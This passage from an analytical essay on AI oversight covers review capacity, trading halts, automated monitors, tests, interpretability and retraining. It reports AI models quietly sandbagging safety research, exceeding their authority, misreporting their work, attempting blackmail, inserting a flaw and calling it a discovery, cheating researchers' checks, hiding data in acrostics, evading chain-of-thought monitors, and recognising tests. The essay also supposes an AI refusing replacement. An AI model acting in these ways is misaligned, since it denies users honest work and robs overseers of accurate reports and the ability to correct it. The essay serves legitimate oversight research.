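Both views can explain part of this. The model seems to have learned that different kinds of wrongdoing go together, as they often do in stories and sometimes in life, so training it to deceive users in one way made it act like a generally bad character. If that is right, training a model to be honest in a few areas could also improve its conduct in others. But the researchers didn't intend to produce a model that praised enslaving people, and developers could cause a similar change by unknowingly rewarding cheating.

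Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular tag. The model often gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions that included the tag, but almost never to those without it. An employer who tested this model without knowing about the tag would conclude that it was decent.

### OpenAI's 2026 models

Developers' own reports show how quickly a model's apparent motives can change. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to do things the user hadn't asked for, though it rarely did. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and attributed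 the improvement to changes at several stages of training. The improvement may well be real, but it is safest to assume it applies only to situations like those in the test.

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI was also receiving complaints about Astra, which sometimes did poor work on AI safety research without saying so. It abandoned approaches that worked and cited obstacles that didn't exist. When OpenAI investigated, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety research scenarios and 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities.

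A professional who objects to a task is supposed to say so. OpenAI suspects that its safety training accidentally rewarded Astra for quietly avoiding sensitive work, and it found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately sabotaging research. This makes the behaviour seem less sinister, but it also means that faulty grading can train a model out of a basic professional norm.

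On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* explains that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in alignment tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

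The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI calls stopping early "laziness", and Jain said it was hard to reduce this while keeping a model within its permitted scope. People's dislike of effort similarly benefits their employers. A clerk who lacks access to a file will often give up, while an agent with no dislike of effort may keep looking for another way in.

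OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of what its tests found, so the tests clearly constrained it to some degree. But OpenAI also chose the standard and judged whether its own model had met it. The problem also persisted. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November report on its next models, which it did release. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

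### Whether an institution may assume good motives

Even if an AI has decent motives, its principals might be wrong to rely on them without checking. Banks require two signatures on large transfers even though most of their staff are honest. Surgical teams count the swabs after an operation, although no surgeon wants to leave one inside a patient. How much an institution should check depends on how confident it is and on what would happen if it were wrong.

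Being wrong about an agent's motives could be much worse when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose a health service employs 1,000 surgeons, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to harm patients for gain. It should expect about ten bad surgeons and has almost no chance of having a hundred. Now suppose it uses 1,000 instances of one model, with a 1% chance that they all have this motive and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of bad agents is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. The service could probably survive ten bad surgeons, because it would have 990 others to notice them and take over their patients.

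A model's good record also may not carry over to its next version. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on staying within its permitted target. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had previously rated it very low, but says that incidents in cybersecurity tests increased its uncertainty. Most institutions that use a model know less about it than its developer does, and they can't inspect or retrain it directly.

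Checking people can weaken the motives an employer wants to rely on. In experiments that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one participant decided how much to give another, who could first demand a minimum amount. Many gave less when the other participant made this demand, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. There is no strong reason to expect an AI to take offence at being checked, so its principals can check it more than they would check a colleague, but they have to consider whether it recognises the checks.

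Institutions may also rely on human motives without having decided to. A benefits office that asks applicants to sign a declaration depends partly on most people's dislike of lying. If AI agents start filling in the forms, the office will depend on the agents' motives too, even though the form looks the same. Reid and colleagues note that some systems rest on the assumption that a human is on the other side, and that this assumption is eroding. To find out whether it can still trust declarations prepared by agents as much as those people fill in themselves, the office could compare a random sample of each with the applicants' bank records.

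## Speed and numbers

A benefits office can compare declarations with bank records only if its staff have time. When people fill in the forms, the office can predict roughly how many will arrive and hire enough staff to check them. Most oversight is planned around how much people can do. An auditor can visit once a year because a company run by people can usually do only so much damage between visits. A tribunal can spend months on an appeal because officials make their decisions slowly too.

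Speeding up decisions but not appeals can overwhelm an appeals system, even when there is no capability gap. In 2016, Australia's welfare department automated the comparison of benefit claims with tax records, and went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week. The program was far less capable than the officials it replaced. It spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights, so the department often demanded money they didn't owe. Some of them appealed and won, but each ruling settled only one person's debt while the letters kept going out. The government didn't give up the method until late 2019.

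### How many people full review would take

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Suppose each agent takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as changing shared code or deleting data, and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing all 3 million daily actions would take 500,000 hours, or 62,500 people working eight hours each. That is about two full-time reviewers per agent, which would remove much of the reason for using agents.

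The figure of 100 a day may be too low. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, which is over 1,000 a day for each of the 30,000 agents. Many were probably trivial, like opening a file, and using 100 means treating about one decision in ten as worth checking.

The company could review a random sample instead. If reviewers check 1% of actions, they have a 1 − 0.99^*k* chance of seeing a fault that occurs *k* times:

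| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewers needed | Chance of seeing a single bad action | Repetitions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62,500 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 6,250 | 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 625 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling works well for catching faults that recur, as they often will among copies of one model. A fault in one action out of 10,000 would occur 300 times a day, so 625 reviewers would probably see it on the first day. But the same reviewers would miss 99% of one-off thefts or back doors. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they look at, which is doubtful when the agents are better at the work than the reviewers are.

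Hiring more people doesn't solve the speed problem. While a reviewer spends ten minutes on one action, the agents take about 20,000 more, and some of those may build on the action she is about to reject.

### A company that doubled its output

Few companies would hire two reviewers for every agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what they do instead. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the code.

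The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

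Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that review was still working, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people were reading less of the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

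The earlier reviews may not have caught much. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* is the title of a 2015 paper by three software researchers. If the title is right, the company lost less protection than the figures suggest, only because it had less to begin with.

The company was unusually keen on AI, and evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026)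 finds that contributors to open-source projects close most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

Even careful companies have a reason to review less. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI cuts the writing time to nothing, the company can work at most five times faster while people still review everything. To go any faster, it has to spend less time on review. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

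A company that counts only merged pull requests won't notice its oversight weakening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that developers directly track whether oversight keeps pace, since most existing data comes from tests of what AI can do.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

One engineer can sometimes supervise a very large amount of AI work. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, was mostly written in a language called Zig until 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The translation took eleven days in May 2026. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and at peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, thinks three engineers would have needed about a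 year.

Sumner couldn't have read all the code. The final change added slightly over a million lines, which would take about 315 working days to read carefully at an assumed 400 lines an hour. He read a lot of it, but mostly he supervised the process that produced it. Two other AI instances reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and under instructions to assume it was wrong. When Sumner noticed agents replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile, he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

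He also had Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. He merged the new version only after it had passed all of them on six platforms, and he made sure the tests were running. The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line of code that ran in the developers' test version was missing from the version for users. However, the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code, a popular programming assistant, was running on the Rust version.

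The case shows that people can accept far more code than they can read if they have a good test that the agents didn't write. It is much weaker evidence for relying on AI reviewers alone, because the tests caught faults that the reviewers had missed. The agents also had an original program to copy, so anyone could settle a dispute about what the new one should do by running the original. A new pension policy or a new AI model has no original to compare it with. The tests were also meant to catch accidental faults, so they might have missed a deliberate flaw like those in the Backdoor Code game.

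### Trading faster than supervisors can react

Financial markets dealt with fast automated agents long before AI companies did. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. According to the joint report by the two American market regulators, the futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

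At 2.45 pm the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover, and most shares were back near their earlier levels by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

On 1 August 2012, an obsolete program started running on one of eight servers at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, because a technician had failed to copy new software to that server. While handling 212 customer orders, the program sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight had set a $2 million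 limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but nothing blocked new orders when the account went over it.

American regulators now rely on automatic controls at both brokers and exchanges. Since 2011, brokers have had to block orders that exceed preset limits before they reach the market, and the regulator fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule. Exchanges refuse trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading in the share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the permitted range for fifteen seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for fifteen minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

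Trading halts can backfire. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to work out the value of funds that owned the paused shares. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, because investors rushed to sell before a halt could lock them in.

### Whether a halt would work for AI agents

A trading halt can be automatic because price is a single number that a computer can read instantly, and a sudden large move is a fairly reliable sign of trouble. All orders pass through an exchange that can refuse them. Stopping is safe because markets already close every afternoon, and the exchange can undo some of the damage afterwards. During the pause, traders who know roughly what a company is worth can come back and bid.

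Some AI work has similar properties. A company can count the money an agent spends, the files it deletes, the emails it sends and the outside computers it contacts, and can block any of these above a limit. Such limits would have saved Knight most of its money, and they work even if no one understands why the agent is acting. They should work about as well on a superhuman agent as on a simple one, provided the agent can't change the limits or get around the system that enforces them.

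Numeric limits are harder to apply to open-ended tasks, because no number falls by 7% when an agent starts to give subtly bad strategic advice or plants a fault in a research result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have been stopped early by a limit on messages, but only if someone had been counting messages on a board nobody knew about. An agent that knew the limits could also stay just below them, or split a large transfer into many small ones.

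Stopping can be dangerous too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into steps that the hospital can undo, as banks do with payments between accounts. But after a halt, somebody still has to decide when to restart. The traders who returned after the five-second pause in 2010 already knew what the shares were worth, whereas an overseer might need weeks to work out what thousands of agents had been doing.

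### Slowing and rationing

People don't have to let AI act so quickly. A company with 625 reviewers could check every consequential action if it ran 300 agents instead of 30,000, or if it limited each of the 30,000 to one such action a day. Either limit would give up 99% of the output, so companies are unlikely to adopt one voluntarily.

Slowing only the most dangerous actions takes much less staff time. If one consequential action in 1,000 is hard to reverse, the agents take 3,000 such actions a day, and 63 people could review them all at ten minutes each. If the company cut that number to 500, the same staff could spend an hour on each. This approach depends on sorting the actions correctly. An agent, or a manager in a hurry, can describe a dangerous action as routine, and a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to an irreversible one.

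Delays also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't accept them. IEX, an American stock exchange, is a small precedent for a delay that applies to everyone. It sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled fibre, which slows them by 350 millionths of a second and removes some of the fastest traders' advantage. Traders accept this because the delay is tiny and they can still use other exchanges. A delay long enough for a person to think would be millions of times longer.

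AI companies disagree about who should slow down and how. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said companies would pace themselves. They were arguing about how fast to develop new models, not how fast existing agents may act, but a company that slows down alone is at a disadvantage in either case. Companies sometimes slow down anyway, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, though by then the harm had already happened.

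### Letting AI do the reviewing

Anthropic deals with these numbers mainly by having software review the agents. A monitor checks every action on the platform, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. The monitor is similar to the limits on brokers' orders, except that it has to judge each action instead of comparing it with a number. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

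At an hour each, those 50 cases would take one person little more than a working week, whereas full review would need 62,500 people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then see about one in every one or two million. Automated systems select the cases that people still decide.

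Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and may make people trust the agents more, which would make a failure more damaging. The monitors may also miss the same faults as the agents if they come from similar models. But he doesn't think people can monitor the agents alone either, and cites three law professors who think it is circular to ask humans to monitor systems built to outperform them.

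Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, raise a more fundamental objection. They accept that manual checks and periodic reviews can't keep up, but argue that each extra layer of automated control leaves less room for human decisions. They want people to define and record what agents are for, and to lead the audits. This would make it easier to hold someone responsible for an agent's task, but it wouldn't give the auditors more time.

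People could audit the monitors by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose one unflagged transcript in 100,000 contains serious misconduct. With 50 million transcripts a week, the monitors would miss about 500 cases weekly. A team that read 1,000 unflagged transcripts a week would have a 1% chance of finding at least one case in any given week, and would need more than a year to have a 50% chance.

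## Testing, inspecting and retraining an AI

Overseers can give an AI a fake opportunity to misbehave, see what it does, erase its memory and try again thousands of times, rather than wait for misconduct to turn up in a random sample of transcripts. They can also examine the model's internal workings, train it to behave differently, and go back to an earlier version if the training goes wrong.

Almost none of the ways to test, inspect and retrain an AI are available to a hospital board overseeing a surgeon. The board could send an actor to ask her for a needless operation, but she would remember him and could warn her colleagues. It can't test a thousand copies of her in a morning, see what she is thinking while she operates, or return her to how she was last spring. In these respects, comparing an AI with a human expert makes the AI look harder to control than it is.

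### Fake opportunities

Suppose an AI would gain *g* from misconduct in a real case and lose *L* from misconduct in a test. Its overseer runs *n* tests for each real case, and the AI can't tell them apart. Any opportunity it sees has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being real. On average, misconduct gains it *g*/(*n* + 1) and costs it *nL*/(*n* + 1), so it refrains when

*nL* > *g*.

This resembles Becker's condition for deterrence, except that the overseer can set the odds. If a hospital sent one actor for every hundred real patients, *n* would be 0.01, and its surgeon would be deterred only if he had more than a hundred times as much to lose as to gain. With 100 tests for each real case, an AI would need just over a hundredth as much to lose as to gain, which matters because most AI systems have so little to lose.

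The ratio of tests to real cases only has to be high for opportunities to do serious harm. Running a hundred tests for every ordinary task would take a lot of resources, but if an agent gets one real chance a year to copy its own weights to an outside server, giving it a hundred fake chances a year takes few.

The AI may recognise some of the tests and behave well in those. If it recognises a share *r*, only the rest deter it, and the condition becomes

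*n*(1 − *r*)*L* > *g*.

With *n* = 100, *L* = 1 and *g* = 50, the tests deter an AI that recognises none of them, since 100 is more than 50. If it recognises 60%, the left side falls to 40 and the AI misbehaves in every case that it doesn't recognise as a test, including the real one. The overseer can add tests to restore deterrence, but she would need more than 5,000 for each real case at *r* = 0.99, and no number of tests is enough if the AI recognises them all.

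The formula also assumes that the AI cares what happens after it fails a test and that the overseer notices the failure. Misconduct is easier for her to notice in a test, because she set up the opportunity and knows where to look. But if she notices only half of it, she needs twice as many tests. A wider capability gap weakens this deterrent, as it does other penalties, and probably also helps the AI recognise more of the tests.

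### Why it helps that an AI can forget

Tests can work even if the overseer has no way to punish the AI, as Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show with a simple model. An AI is either aligned or misaligned, and only the AI knows which. The principal runs *N* tests and then decides whether to give it a real task. A misaligned AI gets *R* if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it does the task properly, and gets nothing if she rejects it. It can't remember earlier tests or distinguish them from the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability *p* every time. If the principal accepts only a perfect record, a misaligned AI expects to get

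*p*^*N* × [*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*].

If it always behaved well, she would accept it, but it would then do the real task properly and lose 1. If it always misbehaved, she would reject it. Its best choice is in between:

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

When *R* is 9, an AI facing one test behaves well 45% of the time, so it has a 45% chance of acceptance. With ten tests, it behaves well 82% of the time but has only a 13% chance of passing them all. With fifty, it behaves well 88% of the time and has about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. More tests make the AI behave better, but they also make the principal more likely to catch it misbehaving.

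As a deliberate worst case, the model assumes that a misaligned AI would rather be rejected than do the job properly. If the AI instead preferred to do the job properly, the principal could use tests to make it always behave well.

Forgetting is important to the result. An agent that remembers its tests can behave perfectly until the last date on which the principal might still be testing it, so she learns nothing from a clean record. She could keep it unsure when testing will end by choosing the number of tests at random. But Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen find that this works only if she can commit to the plan in advance, including the risk of giving the real task to an agent she has barely tested. If the agent forgets, she can screen it without any such commitment.

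In this model, the principal can still almost certainly catch a misaligned AI that partly recognizes tests, as long as it runs enough of them and every clue that the AI might see in the real task also appears in some of the tests. But a single clue that appears only in the real task can make all the tests useless. Testers can easily write a fake email, but they would struggle to fake several months of markets and newspapers reacting to what the AI had done. A superhuman AI might also find clues that its testers didn't know they had left.

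### How many tests models recognise

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models' growing ability to recognise tests had complicated its results. A year later, Apollo spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

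OpenAI got a much lower figure by replaying real work, with Astra voicing suspicion in 9.6% of runs. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and let Astra continue while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A judge asked to identify the original chose the replay 42.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

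The table treats these rates as if they were *r* in the earlier example, where *L* is 1 and *g* is 50:

| Model and test | Runs in which the model voiced suspicion | Deterrent from 100 tests (must exceed 50) | Tests needed for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed coding work | 2.8% | 97.2 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding work | 9.6% | 90.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high effort | 27.7% | 72.3 | 70 |
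| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, very high effort | 41.1% | 58.9 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% | 49.4 | 102 |

The true *r* could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or lower, because a model that voices suspicion may not act on it. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra suspected a test so often and the testing was so short. The replays are more informative. In them, Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol's drew 73, and the difference was just as large when OpenAI left out cases in which either model had voiced suspicion.

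Suspecting that it's being tested can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises inspired by real incidents such as the one with myNetwork. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them. An AI that meets a hundred fake targets for every real one might stop taking any of them seriously, unless misconduct in tests has consequences for it.

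Replays should remain fairly convincing even to a very capable model, because they consist mostly of real work. But they can only repeat situations that have already occurred, so testers have to invent the most important cases, such as one in which an AI could take over a power grid.

### Looking inside a model

A model that recognises a test silently may still give itself away internally. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to translate some of a model's internal activity into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* would change the state of the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

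*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*.

They then multiplied *h* by *J* and applied the model's usual last step, which turns its final state into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those the model is most disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

The researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scenario where a model can blackmail an executive who plans to replace it. As the model read the emails about the executive's affair, before it had written anything, the top words associated with its internal state included "leverage" and "scandal". Others, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that it had recognised a test. The researchers then removed the parts of its internal state associated with 28 words and word fragments like these. The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

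This technique could make tests more useful. In the earlier example, lowering *r* from 0.71 to 0.03 raises the deterrent from 29 to 97. But an overseer would have to make the same change to the model during real work, or the AI might notice the difference. Removing ideas such as "experiment" and "simulation" could also change its behaviour in ways she didn't intend. The model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour hadn't depended entirely on recognising the test.

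Inspection can also catch a fault as it happens. After failing to find a flaw in a program, Claude Opus 4.6 once decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in its internal state as it made this decision, before it wrote anything about deception. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers' training had led to cheat on coding tasks. On forty ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often in this model's internal state and almost never in that of the version before that training.

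Unlike an interview with a surgeon, the method doesn't depend on its subject's honesty. But it mostly detects ideas that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the part of the model they can read. A model might carry out a well-practised deception without using that part, much as a driver changes gear without thinking about it.

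A superhuman model could also plan in terms that people have no words for. Inspection may still reveal simple facts, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested, long after people can no longer follow its plans. Developers also have to be careful about how they use the results, because training a model until the suspicious words disappear might only teach it to hide its deceptions where the method can't detect them.

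### Reading what a model writes

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can search this text for signs of misconduct. It is as if a surgeon had to think aloud throughout an operation. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, but found that it worked less well on GPT-6 Astra than on earlier models.

Part of the reason is that Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave several models difficult questions and a rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra could also pretend to reason about a different question while solving the real one.

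Astra also needs to write less reasoning. It generally wrote less than Sol, and sometimes almost nothing. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that, without writing any reasoning, it may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could, measured by how long the tasks take people. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately little, which occasionally let it escape detection. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

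Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and it doesn't follow that the model would do so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Misconduct that requires such reasoning should therefore still leave a trace, though models will need to write out less of their reasoning if they keep improving.

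Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was less subtle, and that may change. In one exercise, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and picture captions.

OpenAI says it doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning, though it is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by directly rewarding or penalising the written reasoning. The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company needs auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Of the methods discussed here, monitoring written reasoning seems the least likely to keep working when a model is far more capable than its overseers,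 because a more capable model can both write less and choose its words better.

### Changing a model's behaviour

When overseers find a fault, they can try to train it out. In the joint study with Apollo, OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If all training did was raise the share of tests it recognised from zero to 97%, the measured rate would still fall to 0.4%, but the model would behave as badly as before in real work.

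Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the retraining. They chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests, and mostly worked with small open models. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, saw the scores and tried again for up to two days. Each score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

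(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by training for a single test. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

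The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

An experiment in which a weaker model retrained a stronger one is more relevant to the capability gap. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about sixty hours producing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of capabilities, so the result is little evidence about whether people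 could retrain a model far more capable than they are.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI agents doing research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others disguised banned training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but the monitor that confirmed the cases was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

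Retraining works best on a fault that somebody has already noticed and can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about errors that neither people nor AI researchers detect. Even if no agent sabotages the work, a retrained model could look safe because everyone involved had made the same mistake, and its developers would then trust it too much. The danger grows as the capability gap between people and AI widens, because people can check less of the research themselves. A misaligned AI also has a reason to resist retraining or to pretend that it worked.

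Looking inside a model can help show whether training changed more than its test results. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had begun to appear in its internal state, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them. So the training seems to have changed how the model made decisions, at least in the situations they tested.

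### Going back to an earlier version

If training makes a model worse, its developer can discard the result and restore weights saved earlier. This helps protect against accidents like the one that may have taught Astra to quietly avoid safety work. The developer doesn't need to understand what went wrong, and restoring the old weights takes the same steps however capable the model has become.

Saved versions can also help a developer find out when a fault began. If the developer has 1,000 versions from one training run, and the fault persists once it appears, they can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This finds the first faulty version in about ten rounds. Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages of the model that learned to cheat, and found words linked to deception when it had only read documents describing how to cheat and had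 not yet practised any coding tasks.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't help if every saved version has the fault, or if the developer never notices it. It also can't undo what the model has already done or recall copies that somebody else holds. Returning to last year's model might mean losing a year of improvements while competitors kept theirs, so a company may prefer to patch the new model and hope the patch works. An AI that had gained control of its own servers could also refuse to be replaced.

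## Limits on access, and liability for the companies behind an AI

An AI that never gains control of its own servers can't use them to refuse replacement. Keeping dangerous tools out of an agent's reach works whether or not the agent fears punishment, shares its principal's values or keeps the same identity over time. Making a company pay for harm its AI causes doesn't depend on these traits either, because the company has money to lose and its executives have careers to protect, even if the AI has nothing to lose.

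### Locked cupboards

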